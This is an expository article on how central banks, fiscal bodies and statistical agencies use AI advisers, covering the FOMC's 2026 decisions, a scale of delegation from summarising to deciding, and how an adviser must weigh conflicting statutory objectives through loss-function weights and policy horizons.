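# AI Advisers to Central Banks, Budget Offices and Statistical Agencies with Conflicting Mandates

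## How public economic institutions take advice

Central banks, fiscal authorities and statistical agencies steer a country's economy, manage its government's money and measure how both are doing. Each works under a *mandate*, the objectives and limits that law or government sets for it. Most mandates have more than one objective. For example, the US Congress has instructed the country's central bank, the Federal Reserve or "Fed", to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, according to the Fed's *Monetary Policy* page. One policy sometimes serves all three, but when prices rise while jobs disappear, a step that helps with one problem makes the other worse. In a *contested mandate*, the objectives conflict, or the people entitled to interpret the mandate disagree about its meaning or the ranking of its objectives.

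*Policymakers*, the officials with legal authority to decide, rely on advisers to gather evidence, make forecasts and lay out options. For a long time those advisers were economists, who built models to help them. An *AI adviser* is an AI system whose output informs an official decision that a person or committee formally makes. Central banks already use machine learning in statistics, forecasting and bank supervision, according to *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own jointly. Human and AI advisers both have more influence than the word "adviser" suggests, because they choose what to put in front of policymakers.

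### Three kinds of institution, and their distance from ministers

A *central bank* sets the *policy rate*, the short-term interest rate that guides how commercial banks price loans and deposits. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less, which slows price rises and hiring. In his speech *In Our Time* (2026), Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman since May 2026, called short-term rates the predominant tool for the Fed's "dual mandate" of jobs and prices. Changes in the rate are small, so officials measure them in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point.

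A *fiscal authority* plans or assesses what the government will tax, spend and borrow. The term covers both finance ministries and budget offices. A finance ministry drafts budgets and answers to the government of the day. A budget office, such as the US Congressional Budget Office or Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, publishes forecasts and cost estimates that ministers and legislators have to work with, but it does not set taxes or spending.

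A *statistical agency* publishes the figures for inflation, employment or output. It does not set policy, but its staff decide how to measure, and their choices can change figures that policymakers rely on. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, Fed staff estimated that US prices had risen 3.8 percent over the year to August, or 3.6 percent under a method that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency responsible, was about to adopt. The Fed aims for 2 percent, so the change in method alone cut the estimated overshoot by roughly a tenth.

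Law keeps many of these bodies, though not finance ministries, at some distance from ministers. For central banks, the usual reason is timing. A rate cut raises spending and employment fairly soon and inflation later, so an official facing an election soon has a motive to cut that an official with a long fixed term lacks. Statistics and budget forecasts are kept separate because people use them to judge the government, and few would believe them if the government produced them itself. Recent American events show the pressure on central banks. When the Fed raised its rate in September 2026, Irwin (2026) noted in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* that the move risked putting Warsh at odds with President Trump, who has long demanded lower rates. The October decision came six days before the midterm elections. Gioino (2026) reported in *For the first time since 1992,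 a Fed governor and president dissented* that the members who wanted a further rise included Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump has tried to fire.

This independence applies more to how a central bank pursues its goals than to what those goals are. Congress set the Fed's goals, and in Britain the government sets the inflation target while the Bank of England sets the interest rate. An independent central bank may refuse a minister who wants lower rates, but it may not drop a goal it has been given, such as employment.

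### One interest-rate decision, from data to minutes

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the Fed's policy rate. The governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks all join its debates, and twelve of these participants vote. The meeting of 28 and 29 July 2026 is a good example because the members disagreed and the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July set out the arguments on each side.

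The data come first. The price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the Fed's preferred measure, had risen 4.1 percent over the year to May. Unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June. The official PCE figure for June wasn't out yet, so the staff used other price indexes to estimate it at 3.7 percent. Even at this stage, an adviser's choice of figure matters, because 3.7 percent and falling gives a different impression from 4.1 percent. The choice of index matters too. In September, Warsh put core inflation, which leaves out energy and many food prices, at about 3.2 percent on the PCE index but 2.4 percent on the consumer price index (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). A committee that saw only the lower figure might think its work was nearly done.

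The Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* page describes the staff papers that members of the Federal Open Market Committee receive before they meet. The Beige Book, which summarizes what businesses and other contacts in each district have told the Reserve Banks, comes out about two weeks ahead. The agenda, which the Committee's secretariat draws up with the chairman, arrives about a week ahead. Members also receive the Tealbook, in which the staff of the Board of Governors present their analysis and forecast (part A) and the policy options (part B).

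In July 2026 the staff expected inflation to fall over the rest of the year and to be about 2 percent in 2028, with unemployment ending slightly below its longer-run rate. They called the uncertainty substantial and saw the risks to inflation as mostly on the upside. Such forecasts depend on assumptions about both events outside the Fed's control and the Fed's own policy. The July Tealbook is still confidential, but older ones are public. In part A for December 2020, the Federal Reserve's *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020), the staff assumed in their main forecast that Congress would pass no further stimulus, and put a $900 billion package in a side scenario. They also assumed the FOMC would follow a rule that kept the policy rate near zero until unemployment was below 4.1 percent and inflation above 2 percent, which on their forecast meant into 2025. A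 footnote describes the rule as one of many that might fit the Committee's stated strategy. A policymaker who reads only the main forecast is therefore also relying on one interpretation of the mandate.

Other central banks mix the staff's forecast with the policymakers' own views. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, reviewed the Bank of England's process in 2024 and found a blend of staff projections and committee opinion that potentially no one believed, on the account in Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?*

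Advisers shape the decision most plainly in Part B of the Tealbook. For December 2019, the staff wrote three alternatives, A, B and C, all of which left the rate unchanged (Federal Reserve, *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy*, 2019). The alternatives differed in wording. In B, inflation rates "are running" below 2 percent; in A, they "continue to run" below it. The staff wrote C for a future time when the Committee might want to signal a rise. They left out a paragraph on the state of the economy because they thought an account of the recent data would clash with C's message. Investors put the odds of a quarter-point cut at about 10 percent, but none of the drafts included one.

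In December 2019, all three policy alternatives that Federal Reserve staff drafted for the Committee kept the interest rate unchanged. The Committee had just cut rates and had indicated that it would make no further change unless the outlook shifted materially. The staff had prepared a range of options for the stance of policy in their September 2019 report, and in January 2020 all three alternatives again kept the rate unchanged. The alternatives therefore reflected the policymakers' views at least as much as they shaped them. Still, a member with doubts in December would have found no draft proposing a different rate.

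At the meeting, the staff also brief the members in person. In December 2020, Lorie Logan, then an official at the New York Fed, opened her *Material for Briefing on Financial Developments and Open Market Operations* with a short list of questions, including how markets had balanced a worsening near-term outlook against good news on vaccines. The questions were sensible, but the briefers chose them, and a member who cared about a different one had to raise it unprompted.

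In July 2026 participants debated whether to raise the rate or wait. They generally thought the inflation outlook could become clearer in the weeks before the next meeting. Several wanted to raise the rate by 25 basis points immediately because price pressures looked broad, and a few of those argued that moving early would probably help avoid a steeper and costlier series of rises later. The Committee voted nine to three to hold the rate at 3½ to 3¾ percent. The dissenters were Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Logan, who gave the 2020 briefing and was now a Reserve Bank president with a vote. At its next meeting the Committee voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter point, its first rise in three years (Mueller 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*).

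The Committee releases a short statement on the day of the decision and its minutes three weeks later. The minutes can show that a decision was closer than the vote suggested. In October 2026 the FOMC held the rate again by ten votes to two, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). The minutes later described that decision as "a close call" (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). Transcripts and Tealbooks stay closed for about five years, so outsiders will have to wait until about 2031 to see what the staff advised in July 2026 and judge whether the advice was good.

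### Hawks and doves

Commentators sort policymakers into *hawks*, who give more weight to low inflation, and *doves*, who give more weight to employment. A vote is weaker evidence for these labels than it seems, because policymakers can also disagree about the risks. In October 2025 the FOMC cut its rate by 25 basis points, though Jeffrey Schmid wanted no cut and Stephen Miran wanted a cut of 50. Central Banking's *Fed cuts rates with dissenting votes in both directions* attributed the split to differing views of the risks to employment and prices.

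Schmid fits the hawk label fairly well. American Banker's *Fed's rate cut trajectory unclear as dueling dissents emerge* took his dissent as a sign that some members feared rising inflation more than a weaker labour market. Miran is harder to place because he argued that Trump's tariff and immigration policies had changed the structure of the economy, making the existing rate far more restrictive than most people supposed. A hawk who believed this could have voted the same way. Members may also disagree about wording. In April 2026 four members dissented, the most since October 1992, and three of them objected only to a phrase hinting at a future cut, according to the Daily Herald's *Federal Reserve keeps key rate unchanged even as four officials dissent* (2026). An AI adviser that inferred each member's priorities from the voting record would probably mistake some beliefs about the economy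 for priorities.

### Language models, and what alignment asks of an adviser

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts the connections slightly to improve it. Most current models use the transformer, a 2017 design in which the network interprets each word using the words around it. The BIS gives the example of "rock", which means one thing near "Beatles" and another near "Oscar". A program that can continue any text can also answer a question, summarise a report or, given a few examples, extend a series of numbers. Developers usually train it further on examples and ratings of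 good answers, which affects its tone and can affect its leanings. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and machine learning, as the BIS explains, aims at correct predictions on new data, with less emphasis on how the model reaches them.

*Alignment* means that an AI system pursues the ends that the people responsible for it intend. For an adviser, this means serving the ends of those it advises, within their legal authority. An adviser's *principals* are the people or bodies it acts for. Alignment requires accuracy, but accuracy is not enough. An adviser could forecast inflation very accurately and still serve the FOMC badly, by leaving out an option members would have wanted to see or by deciding for itself how to rank their goals.

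By law, the authority to set the rate belongs to the whole Committee. If a chairman asked for a briefing that hid the case for a rate rise from the other members, an adviser that complied would be helping one official against the body it is meant to serve. An adviser also cannot assume that its principals see a conflict between their goals. Warsh, for example, does not believe that the two goals of the dual mandate conflict, since high inflation itself harms prosperity.

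### Three ways advice can fail

Advice can fail because the forecast is wrong, because the advice is aimed at the wrong objective, or because the institution uses good advice badly. A more capable model mainly helps with the first problem.

In December 2020 the Fed's staff wrongly forecast that core inflation would reach only 1.9 percent by 2023. One of their assumptions failed almost at once, when Congress passed a stimulus of about $900 billion later that month and a much larger one in March. In August 2026 Warsh counted 65 months of sustained, elevated inflation, which would put its start in the spring of 2021.

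Britain had a similar experience. Inflation there reached 11.1 percent, and the forecast errors helped prompt Bernanke's review for the Bank of England, according to the Economics Observatory. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) formally evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts and found them accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. Bernanke recommended better models, but he also wanted staff and policymakers to learn from past errors, quantify risks and explain them better.

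An AI adviser can forecast accurately and still pursue the wrong objective. Suppose that in July 2026 an adviser correctly forecast that inflation would return to 2 percent in 2028, but recommended a steep rise in interest rates anyway because its builders had told it to reach 2 percent as fast as possible, regardless of the effect on jobs. Checking its forecasts against events would never expose this fault, because its figures would all be right.

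People can misuse sound advice by treating a projection as a promise. Four times a year, FOMC participants submit economic projections, which the Fed publishes in summary. Warsh cites evidence that expectations in surveys and markets move away from the previous projections too slowly, and he thinks *forward guidance* (official signals about future rates) may well have delayed the response to inflation in 2021. In his account, it affected policymakers as well as markets, because policymakers had partly committed themselves to a path for interest rates and were less free to change course when the data changed. Warsh is a long-standing critic of forward guidance, so his reading of 2021 is not neutral, though he helped introduce the practice during the 2008 financial crisis and still calls it essential for that time.

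## Degrees of delegation, and what institutions use today

An AI adviser's influence depends largely on which tasks officials give it. A program that finds old speeches on a topic has less influence over an interest rate than one that proposes the rate. These tasks fall on a six-step scale of delegation, and every step involves some judgement about what matters, even those that look clerical.

| Step | What the system might produce for a rate decision | The value judgement in it |
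|---|---|---|
| Finding and summarising | A two-page digest of reports from businesses | Which facts matter enough to keep |
| Classifying | A label, such as "hawkish" for a speech or "suspect" for a figure | Where a category ends, and which wrong label is worse |
| Forecasting | Inflation in two years' time | Which errors to avoid most, and what policy to assume |
| Setting out options | Three draft decisions | Which choices count as reasonable |
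| Recommending | A rise of 25 basis points | How to rank the objectives |
| Deciding | The rate itself | All of these, with no official reviewing the result first |

The scale ranks how much of a decision officials hand over, not how much damage a mistake would do. A program that summarises the evidence for a rate meeting is at the bottom of the scale, but its mistakes could do serious damage, unlike those of a program at the top that decides by itself where to file a receipt.

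### The judgement inside a summary, a label and a forecast

Suppose ten of the twelve Federal Reserve districts report steady hiring and two report layoffs. "Hiring was steady in most districts" is a true summary. Omitting the layoffs would not change a hawk's vote, but it might change an undecided dove's. A fact deserves space in a briefing if it could change the reader's decision, and which facts could do that depends on how much the reader cares about jobs and about prices. Anyone writing one short summary for a divided committee therefore has to assume something about those priorities, and a language model does so even if nobody has told it what to assume.

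With classifying, the hidden choice is about mistakes. Say a program estimates the probability *p* that a figure in a bank's report is wrong. Let *F* be the cost of troubling an expert with a figure that turns out to be right, and *M* the cost of letting a wrong one through. The program should flag the figure when the expected cost of silence, *p* × *M*, is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − *p*) × *F*. That works out as

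*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the program should flag anything with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Data can be used to estimate that chance, *p*, but a person has to choose how much weight to give a false alarm, *F*, and a missed error, *M*. When commercial banks screen payments for money laundering, it is not uncommon for 95 percent or more of the alerts to be false, according to the BIS. Anyone who knowingly flags a payment with a 5 percent chance of being criminal is making a value judgment, which may well be right, that a missed crime is at least 19 times as bad as a wasted inquiry.

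Forecasts involve a similar choice. If inflation next year has a 70 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 30 percent chance of being 4 percent, a model built to minimise its average squared error will forecast the mean, 2.6 percent. A model built to minimise its average absolute error will forecast the median, 2 percent. Both models have the odds right, but a committee might raise rates if it saw only the first forecast and wait if it saw only the second. Squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones, and whether they should depends on how much harm they do.

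The judgements in the last three steps are easier to see. The Fed staff's three drafts for December 2019 all left the rate unchanged, which shows how a menu of options can exclude a choice. A recommendation also requires ranking objectives, so two advisers who agree on every forecast can still recommend different rates.

### Searching and labelling

Central banks have worked on the lower steps for years. Even before the rise of generative AI, a majority of central banks in both advanced and emerging economies were using AI and large data sets in areas including monetary policy, according to a survey that the BIS cites. In a later survey, in autumn 2024, about 95 percent of respondents said they were discussing AI for internal use. It is hard to infer much about delegation from either result, because a bank that searches its archive with a language model and a bank that drafts policy options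 with one would both count as users.

Search and summarising are prominent in BIS's *Data science in central banking* (2026), a collection of papers from March on generative AI. It has chapters on summarising documents, extracting information from them and searching for data, as well as on supervision and forecasting, and its overview describes the advances as promising but often embryonic. One safeguard it describes is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a trusted collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but the model can't report a document that the search didn't find. A briefing could therefore cite a reliable source for every sentence and still omit the one staff paper with the opposing argument.

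The clearest measured result at the classifying step comes from the BIS's own central bank language models. BIS researchers further trained two open-source language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers. The BIS reports that accuracy in handling monetary terms rose from roughly 50–60 percent to about 90 percent. The BIS says the retraining also improved the classification of policy stances, but the 90 percent figure measures how well a model handles central bankers' vocabulary, so a policymaker can't take it as the chance that a "hawkish" label is correct. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, so the comparison doesn't show whether current general-purpose models need the same retraining.

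Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, uses a system called MILA (Monetary-Intelligent Language Agent), which it presented in 2025, to assess how hawkish or dovish the European Central Bank's communications are. The categories that such tools use are themselves disputed. One reader takes the sentence "Inflation is still too high, but we expect it to fall as demand weakens" as a promise to stay firm, another takes it as a hint of lower rates, and an economist might call it a forecast with no stance. The speaker may have been ambiguous on purpose, but a system that has to choose a label must pick one reading.

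Retraining also improved the BIS models' forecasts of how markets respond to policy announcements. Relying on such forecasts could worsen what Warsh calls a hall-of-mirrors problem. He argues that if markets rely on the Fed's guidance while the Fed relies on market prices, both are more likely to miss new developments. If a central bank chose the wording that its model predicted would calm investors, and investors read that wording with similar models, market prices would increasingly reflect the bank's choice of words and become a poorer guide to the economy.

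Institutions can also use labels to estimate public opinion. The BIS describes a program that picks out social media messages about prices and sorts them by whether they signal higher inflation, lower inflation or neither. The daily balance between the groups serves as a measure of what people expect. This measure is available much sooner than household survey results, but it covers only people who post about prices, and they may differ from the rest of the public.

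Some classifiers have the more modest job of checking data for errors. An *isolation forest* repeatedly splits a data set at random and treats a figure as suspicious if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The European Central Bank has applied the method to the data behind the euro short-term rate, a benchmark for what banks pay to borrow overnight. The BIS recommends that such a program first flag possible errors, and that experts then review them and give feedback to improve the program. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Bank of Canada already has a pipeline in full operation that detects anomalies in the data financial institutions submit to regulators. The paper, posted in May, gives the views of its authors, three of whom work at the Bank, and not the Bank's official position.

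### Nowcasts and forecasts

*Nowcasting* means estimating the current state of the economy before the official figures arrive, as the Fed's staff had to do with June's inflation in July 2026. Machine learning comes closest to the rate decision in this work. The New York Fed's system reduces a wide range of economic series to a few common factors and uses those to project output. The BIS says this approach makes nowcasts substantially more accurate, but it gives no figure for the gain.

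Canadian researchers have tried more unusual sources. Chapman and colleagues list studies that nowcast the economy from payments data, track business closures through Google Maps and estimate spare capacity from what executives tell investors on earnings calls. One study used machine learning to measure the emotion in the words, voices and facial expressions of Fed chairs testifying to Congress, and also measured the markets' response. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from some machine learning in forecasting and text analysis, few of the projects use AI intensively.

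Some tools go further and offer a diagnosis. The BIS describes a neural network that splits services inflation into the parts due to inertia, expectations, pressure from abroad and the *output gap* (how far the economy is running above or below its capacity). This is close to policy advice, because a committee that believes rising expectations are pushing up prices has a strong reason to raise rates, while one that blames foreign energy costs may prefer to wait for them to pass. The split depends on the network's structure and the historical data it was trained on. A forecast of next month's inflation can be checked against the official figure in a few weeks, but statistical agencies don't publish a breakdown by cause to check the split against.

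Another problem, Chapman and colleagues point out, is that unofficial data often lack the consistent definitions of official statistics. AI also makes past results hard to replicate, because the text a tool learns from keeps changing. If an index of business sentiment falls between the July and September meetings, firms may have become gloomier, or the supplier may have updated the model in August. To find out which, the staff would need to keep the old version and run both on the same documents.

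General-purpose language models might eventually replace some specialised models. The BIS reports that they can take on new forecasting tasks with similar accuracy after seeing only a few examples, whereas economists have to choose a traditional model's inputs by hand and adjust it when the focus shifts. But choosing inputs by hand has an advantage, because it forces economists to say what the forecast depends on, and colleagues can then challenge the choice.

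### Warsh's prediction

Fed chairman Warsh is the most senior official to predict a large change. On 16 October 2026, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, he said that AI would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy". The quotation comes from a post by the reporter Nick Timiraos, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is* (2026). Timiraos summarised Warsh's reason as better forecasts. Warsh complained that "we torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend in inflation, and predicted that this would end soon. ThaiPublica's *IMF ชวน “เควิน วอร์ช” ไขโจทย์ AI เปลี่ยนโลก* (2026) also reported that he expects AI to change both the economy and how central banks conduct policy.

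The remark about torturing data, made in an interview with Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, concerns AI as an adviser. Other coverage concentrated on AI as an economic event. Brown (2026), in *Warsh signals steady Fed outlook despite inflation jump*, reported that Warsh called the surge of investment probably the most important thing happening on the upside in the global economy. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (ABC News, 2026) emphasizes timing, because spending on AI raises demand before it raises what the economy can supply. AI could therefore change monetary policy even if no central banker used it, by making inflation and productivity behave differently.

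Taken at face value, the remark places AI at the forecasting step, where it would help the Committee see underlying inflation more clearly and leave the response to the Committee. In his August speech, Warsh was more cautious about how soon this could happen, calling accuracy in economic forecasting "still just an aspiration". He also considered whether the Fed could commit to a formula such as a *Taylor rule*, which calculates the policy rate from inflation and the state of the economy. He said economic knowledge doesn't extend that far, "at least not yet", and that he and his colleagues would try to build more reliable models and more robust rules to guide decisions.

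Those last words suggest how better forecasting could lead to more delegation. If a model forecast well enough that a simple rule based on it worked reliably, a committee would have to explain any departure from the rule, and members might find it easier to follow the rule. Moving from forecasting to deciding would then require no new technology. Warsh was not proposing this, and he gave a reason to doubt that it would work, since he said the factors most relevant to policy vary over time.

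### Options, recommendations and decisions

In rate setting, the systems described above go no further than forecasting. None of them drafts policy options, recommends a policy rate or sets one. Researchers have simulated whole committees with language models, but these simulations do not set actual interest rates.

This is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem. If a member of the Fed's staff had used a language model to draft one of the alternatives for a 2026 meeting, the public would probably not learn of it until the Tealbook was released in about 2031, and then only if the document mentioned it. Staff could also begin delegating drafting without noticing. An economist might ask a model to tidy the wording of three options, then ask whether any option is missing. The second request moves the model from editing the options to helping choose them, though no one has decided that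 it should.

Central banks are more willing to let software act alone on routine work. Chapman and colleagues describe a bot with AI features that files documents for the Bank of Canada's payment and settlement operations. It replaced a paper process, improved accuracy and freed staff for other tasks. Staff also used to move payments data on physical hard drives, which could take one to two weeks. Automated pipelines now bring in most of the data, but people still verify and validate it.

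The paper predicts that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, will take over much of that checking. People would at first deal with complex or ambiguous cases, and later help the agents learn to handle new types of anomaly. But the agent would also decide which cases are ambiguous enough to need a person, so it would never refer a payment it was confidently wrong about. That matters little for one payment record, but the same design would be riskier in a rate briefing, where the system would decide which disagreements the Committee needed to hear about.

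### Whether AI that selects the evidence only supports decisions

Officials often describe AI as an aid to people who remain in charge. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in September 2025 that the bank was not using AI to formulate or set monetary policy. Chapman and colleagues want human oversight of AI and warn against overreliance on automated decisions. An assurance like Bullock's can be entirely true, but a committee that makes its own decisions still can't weigh evidence that an AI search or summary has left out.

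Experts who review only the figures a program flags can clear its false alarms, but they won't find the errors it missed. Suppose banks report 10,000 figures, of which 100 are wrong. A program flags 150 figures, and 80 of those are real errors. Experts review the flagged figures and correctly clear all 70 false alarms, but the other 20 errors are among the 9,850 figures they never looked at. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, the experts would have to check about 1,400 unflagged figures chosen at random. Some institutions look for missed errors. The BIS describes an assessment that compared what several algorithms flagged with outliers that people had identified by hand. But this takes much more work than reviewing alerts, and institutions usually buy the program to save work.

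Summaries are harder to check because there is no agreed list of what they should contain. A hawk and a dove reading the same summary of hiring in the twelve Federal Reserve districts would count different omissions as errors, and both could be right.

Human staff also select evidence, as the Fed's own briefers do. An AI system has the advantage that staff can run it again with different instructions, compare the results and count what it leaves out. Doing this with a colleague would be slow and might cause offence. But when a committee has several human advisers, one may notice what another missed. If every division of a central bank summarises its documents with the same model, all the briefings could omit the same kind of fact. The risk may extend across countries, because Chapman and colleagues expect tight budgets to push central banks towards developing such tools together.

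Warsh wants the Fed to receive the full range of ideas that may inform its decisions, and not to crowd out views on the economy. He was not discussing AI briefings, but a central bank could test a summarising system against that standard before relying on it. Economists of different outlooks would read a full set of documents and list the facts that might change their vote, then check how many of those facts appeared in the summary. If the system included the facts listed by hawks more often than those listed by doves, it would be influencing policy, whatever its official role. The results that central banks have published for the systems above cover accuracy and efficiency, but not whether the summaries favour one outlook.

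The test would have to be repeated whenever the model changed, and it would work only if the bank kept the documents the system left out. Without those documents, historians will be able to read what the Committee read in the 2026 Tealbooks, but not what a program had omitted.

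## When statutory objectives conflict

Any recommendation on interest rates implies a ranking of objectives. The obvious place for an AI adviser to look for that ranking is the law, though laws differ in how much they help. Some list several equally ranked objectives, and some put one objective above the rest. Others limit the means officials may use, or name an objective so loosely that officials must decide what it means.

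### Four structures in real laws

*Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* of the Federal Reserve Act lists three goals for the Fed without ranking them. People still call this a dual mandate because, as the Federal Reserve explains, long-term interest rates should settle at moderate levels once prices are stable and people who want work can find it. An adviser to the Fed therefore has to weigh two objectives, price stability and employment, and Congress has not specified how much weight each should get.

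Reading the statute literally would not resolve the conflict. It requires the Fed to keep the long-run growth of money and credit in line with the economy's potential so as to promote the three goals. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026), which sets out the FOMC's strategy, omits money growth and names the policy rate as the main tool. Warsh thinks the Fed should pay attention to money but admits that this view is unfashionable.

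The European Central Bank has ranked objectives. Its primary objective, under Article 127 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016), is to maintain price stability. It must also support the European Union's general economic policies, but "without prejudice to" price stability. It may therefore help employment only where this does not endanger stable prices.

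The same article also constrains the ECB by requiring it to respect the principle of an open market economy with free competition. Article 123 sets a sharper constraint by forbidding the ECB to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. Officials can pursue an objective more or less successfully, but they either respect a constraint or break it. An adviser should therefore discard any option that breaks a constraint before comparing the others, however well that option would control inflation.

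"General economic policies" is a vague objective. The treaty ties those policies to the Union's wider aims, which range from full employment to protecting the environment. Banco de España's *What is the ECB's monetary policy strategy?* lists employment, financial stability and climate change among the things the ECB's Governing Council considers, but another council could justify choosing others.

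The Fed's "maximum employment" goal is vague too. The FOMC has defined stable prices as 2 percent inflation, but it declines to set a number for employment because the maximum is not directly measurable and changes over time. An adviser has to estimate the maximum before it can assess whether employment is above or below it. If unemployment is 4.5 percent, an adviser that estimates the sustainable unemployment rate at 4 percent will find that too few people are in work, while one that estimates it at 5 percent will find that too many are.

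### One interest rate and two targets

In the 1950s the economist Jan Tinbergen pointed out that a policymaker with several independent targets generally needs at least as many independent instruments. A central bank that mainly uses one interest rate has too few instruments for two such targets.

For example, suppose inflation is 1.7 percentage points too high and unemployment is 1 point too high. Each point on the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.3 points and raises unemployment by 0.5. (The inflation figure matches the American overshoot in August 2026, but the other numbers are invented, and real central banks know the effects of their policies much less precisely.) If the bank raises its rate by *x* points, the gaps become

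inflation gap = 1.7 − 0.3*x*

unemployment gap = 1 + 0.5*x*

The bank would have to raise the rate by about 5.7 points to close the inflation gap and cut it by 2 points to close the unemployment gap, so it can't do both.

Tinbergen's rule holds only in general, because one policy change can sometimes meet two targets. If inflation were 0.6 points too high and unemployment 1 point too low, raising the interest rate by 2 points would fix both. An exact match would be a coincidence, but rough agreement is common, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026). In a typical recession, unemployment is too high and inflation too low, and a rate cut helps with both. In an overheating economy, a rate rise does. The hard case is when both are too high, as in the earlier example.

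A second instrument helps only if its effects differ from those of the first. If buying bonds changed inflation and unemployment in the same proportion as a rate cut, a central bank could use both tools and still not hit both targets.

The same reasoning applies when a central bank takes on a third target, such as preventing a debt crisis. Ilek and Cohen (2023), in *A Semi-Structural Model with Household Debt for Israel*, describe a dispute among economists over raising interest rates to discourage excessive borrowing. Supporters point to the damage a wave of defaults can do. The economist Lars Svensson would leave the problem to separate policies with their own goals, such as limits on lending, because raising rates for this purpose may work against stable inflation and output. In Ilek and Cohen's model, the central bank does better if it responds to changes in household borrowing costs,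 because those changes affect its main goals. An AI adviser that simply added financial stability to the interest rate's targets would take a side in this dispute.

### Putting a weight on each miss

When policymakers can't hit both targets, they have to decide how far to miss each one. Economists often express that decision as a *loss function*, a formula that scores an outcome by how far it misses each objective, with a weight on each miss. A common version is

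*L* = (inflation gap)² + λ × (unemployment gap)²

and the best policy is the one that makes *L* smallest. The *weight* λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the number that says how much missing the employment goal counts against missing the inflation goal. At λ = 1, a one-point miss on unemployment is as bad as a one-point miss on inflation, and at λ = 2 it is twice as bad. Hawks have a low λ and doves a high one.

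In the example, the loss is

*L* = (1.7 − 0.3*x*)² + λ(1 + 0.5*x*)²

Consider a very small rise in the rate. It reduces the inflation part of the loss at a rate of 2 × 0.3 × 1.7, or 1.02, and increases the unemployment part at a rate of λ × 2 × 0.5 × 1, or just λ. The rise is therefore worthwhile only if λ is less than 1.02. Each further rise achieves less, because the inflation gap has shrunk, and costs more, because the unemployment gap has grown. The bank should stop where the two effects are equal:

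1.02 − 0.18*x* = λ(1 + 0.5*x*)

*x* = (1.02 − λ) / (0.18 + 0.5λ)

| λ | Best change in the policy rate | Inflation gap afterwards | Unemployment gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Rise of 2.5 points | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | Almost none | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Cut of 0.8 points | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Three advisers who share a forecast and a view of how interest rates work would still disagree, with one recommending a large rise, another no change and the third a cut. Better data would not settle their disagreement. Somebody has to choose λ, the relative weight on the objectives, and deciding who should do so is more a question of authority than of economics.

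The formula can also be used to infer λ from a recommendation. An adviser that recommends a rise of 1 point in this example is acting as if λ were 0.56, whether or not anyone has told it to use a weight. This inference holds only if the adviser uses the example's assumptions about the economy. If it assumed that interest rates had a stronger effect on inflation, the same recommendation would imply a different λ.

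The formula is a simplification, and some economists reject its shape. It treats a miss above the target as exactly as bad as an equal miss below, so unemployment a point too low counts as a failure. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) reviews criticisms of this kind and suggests an alternative in which central banks also differ in how much they worry about bad outcomes. A committee could reasonably care more about a small risk of very high inflation than about the average result, and the single number λ would not capture that.

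### What a strict ranking demands

Under a strict ranking, no gain in employment can make up for missing the inflation target. In the formula, λ is zero, and the best interest rate change is 1.02 / 0.18, a rise of about 5.7 points. Inflation returns to target, but unemployment ends up 3.8 points too high instead of 1. If only one interest rate hits the inflation target, the secondary objective, employment, cannot affect the choice.

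In its strategy statement, the ECB (2025) confirmed that it aims for its inflation target over the "medium term", a phrase that does not appear in the treaty's ranking of objectives. The ECB accepts that short-term misses are inevitable and says the right response to a miss depends on its source, size and likely duration. As long as people still expect inflation to return to normal, the ECB may also take account of other considerations relevant to price stability.

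Suppose that 1.2 points of the inflation gap come from a jump in energy prices and will disappear within two years without any action. A bank that must hit its target in two years then only has to remove the other 0.5 points, which takes a rise of about 1.7 points instead of 5.7. If the whole gap were going to disappear in that time, the bank would not have to act. A longer horizon also leaves more than one path back to the target, so the bank can choose the one with fewer job losses without breaking the ranking. An adviser that picks the horizon can therefore affect the recommendation as much as one that picks λ.

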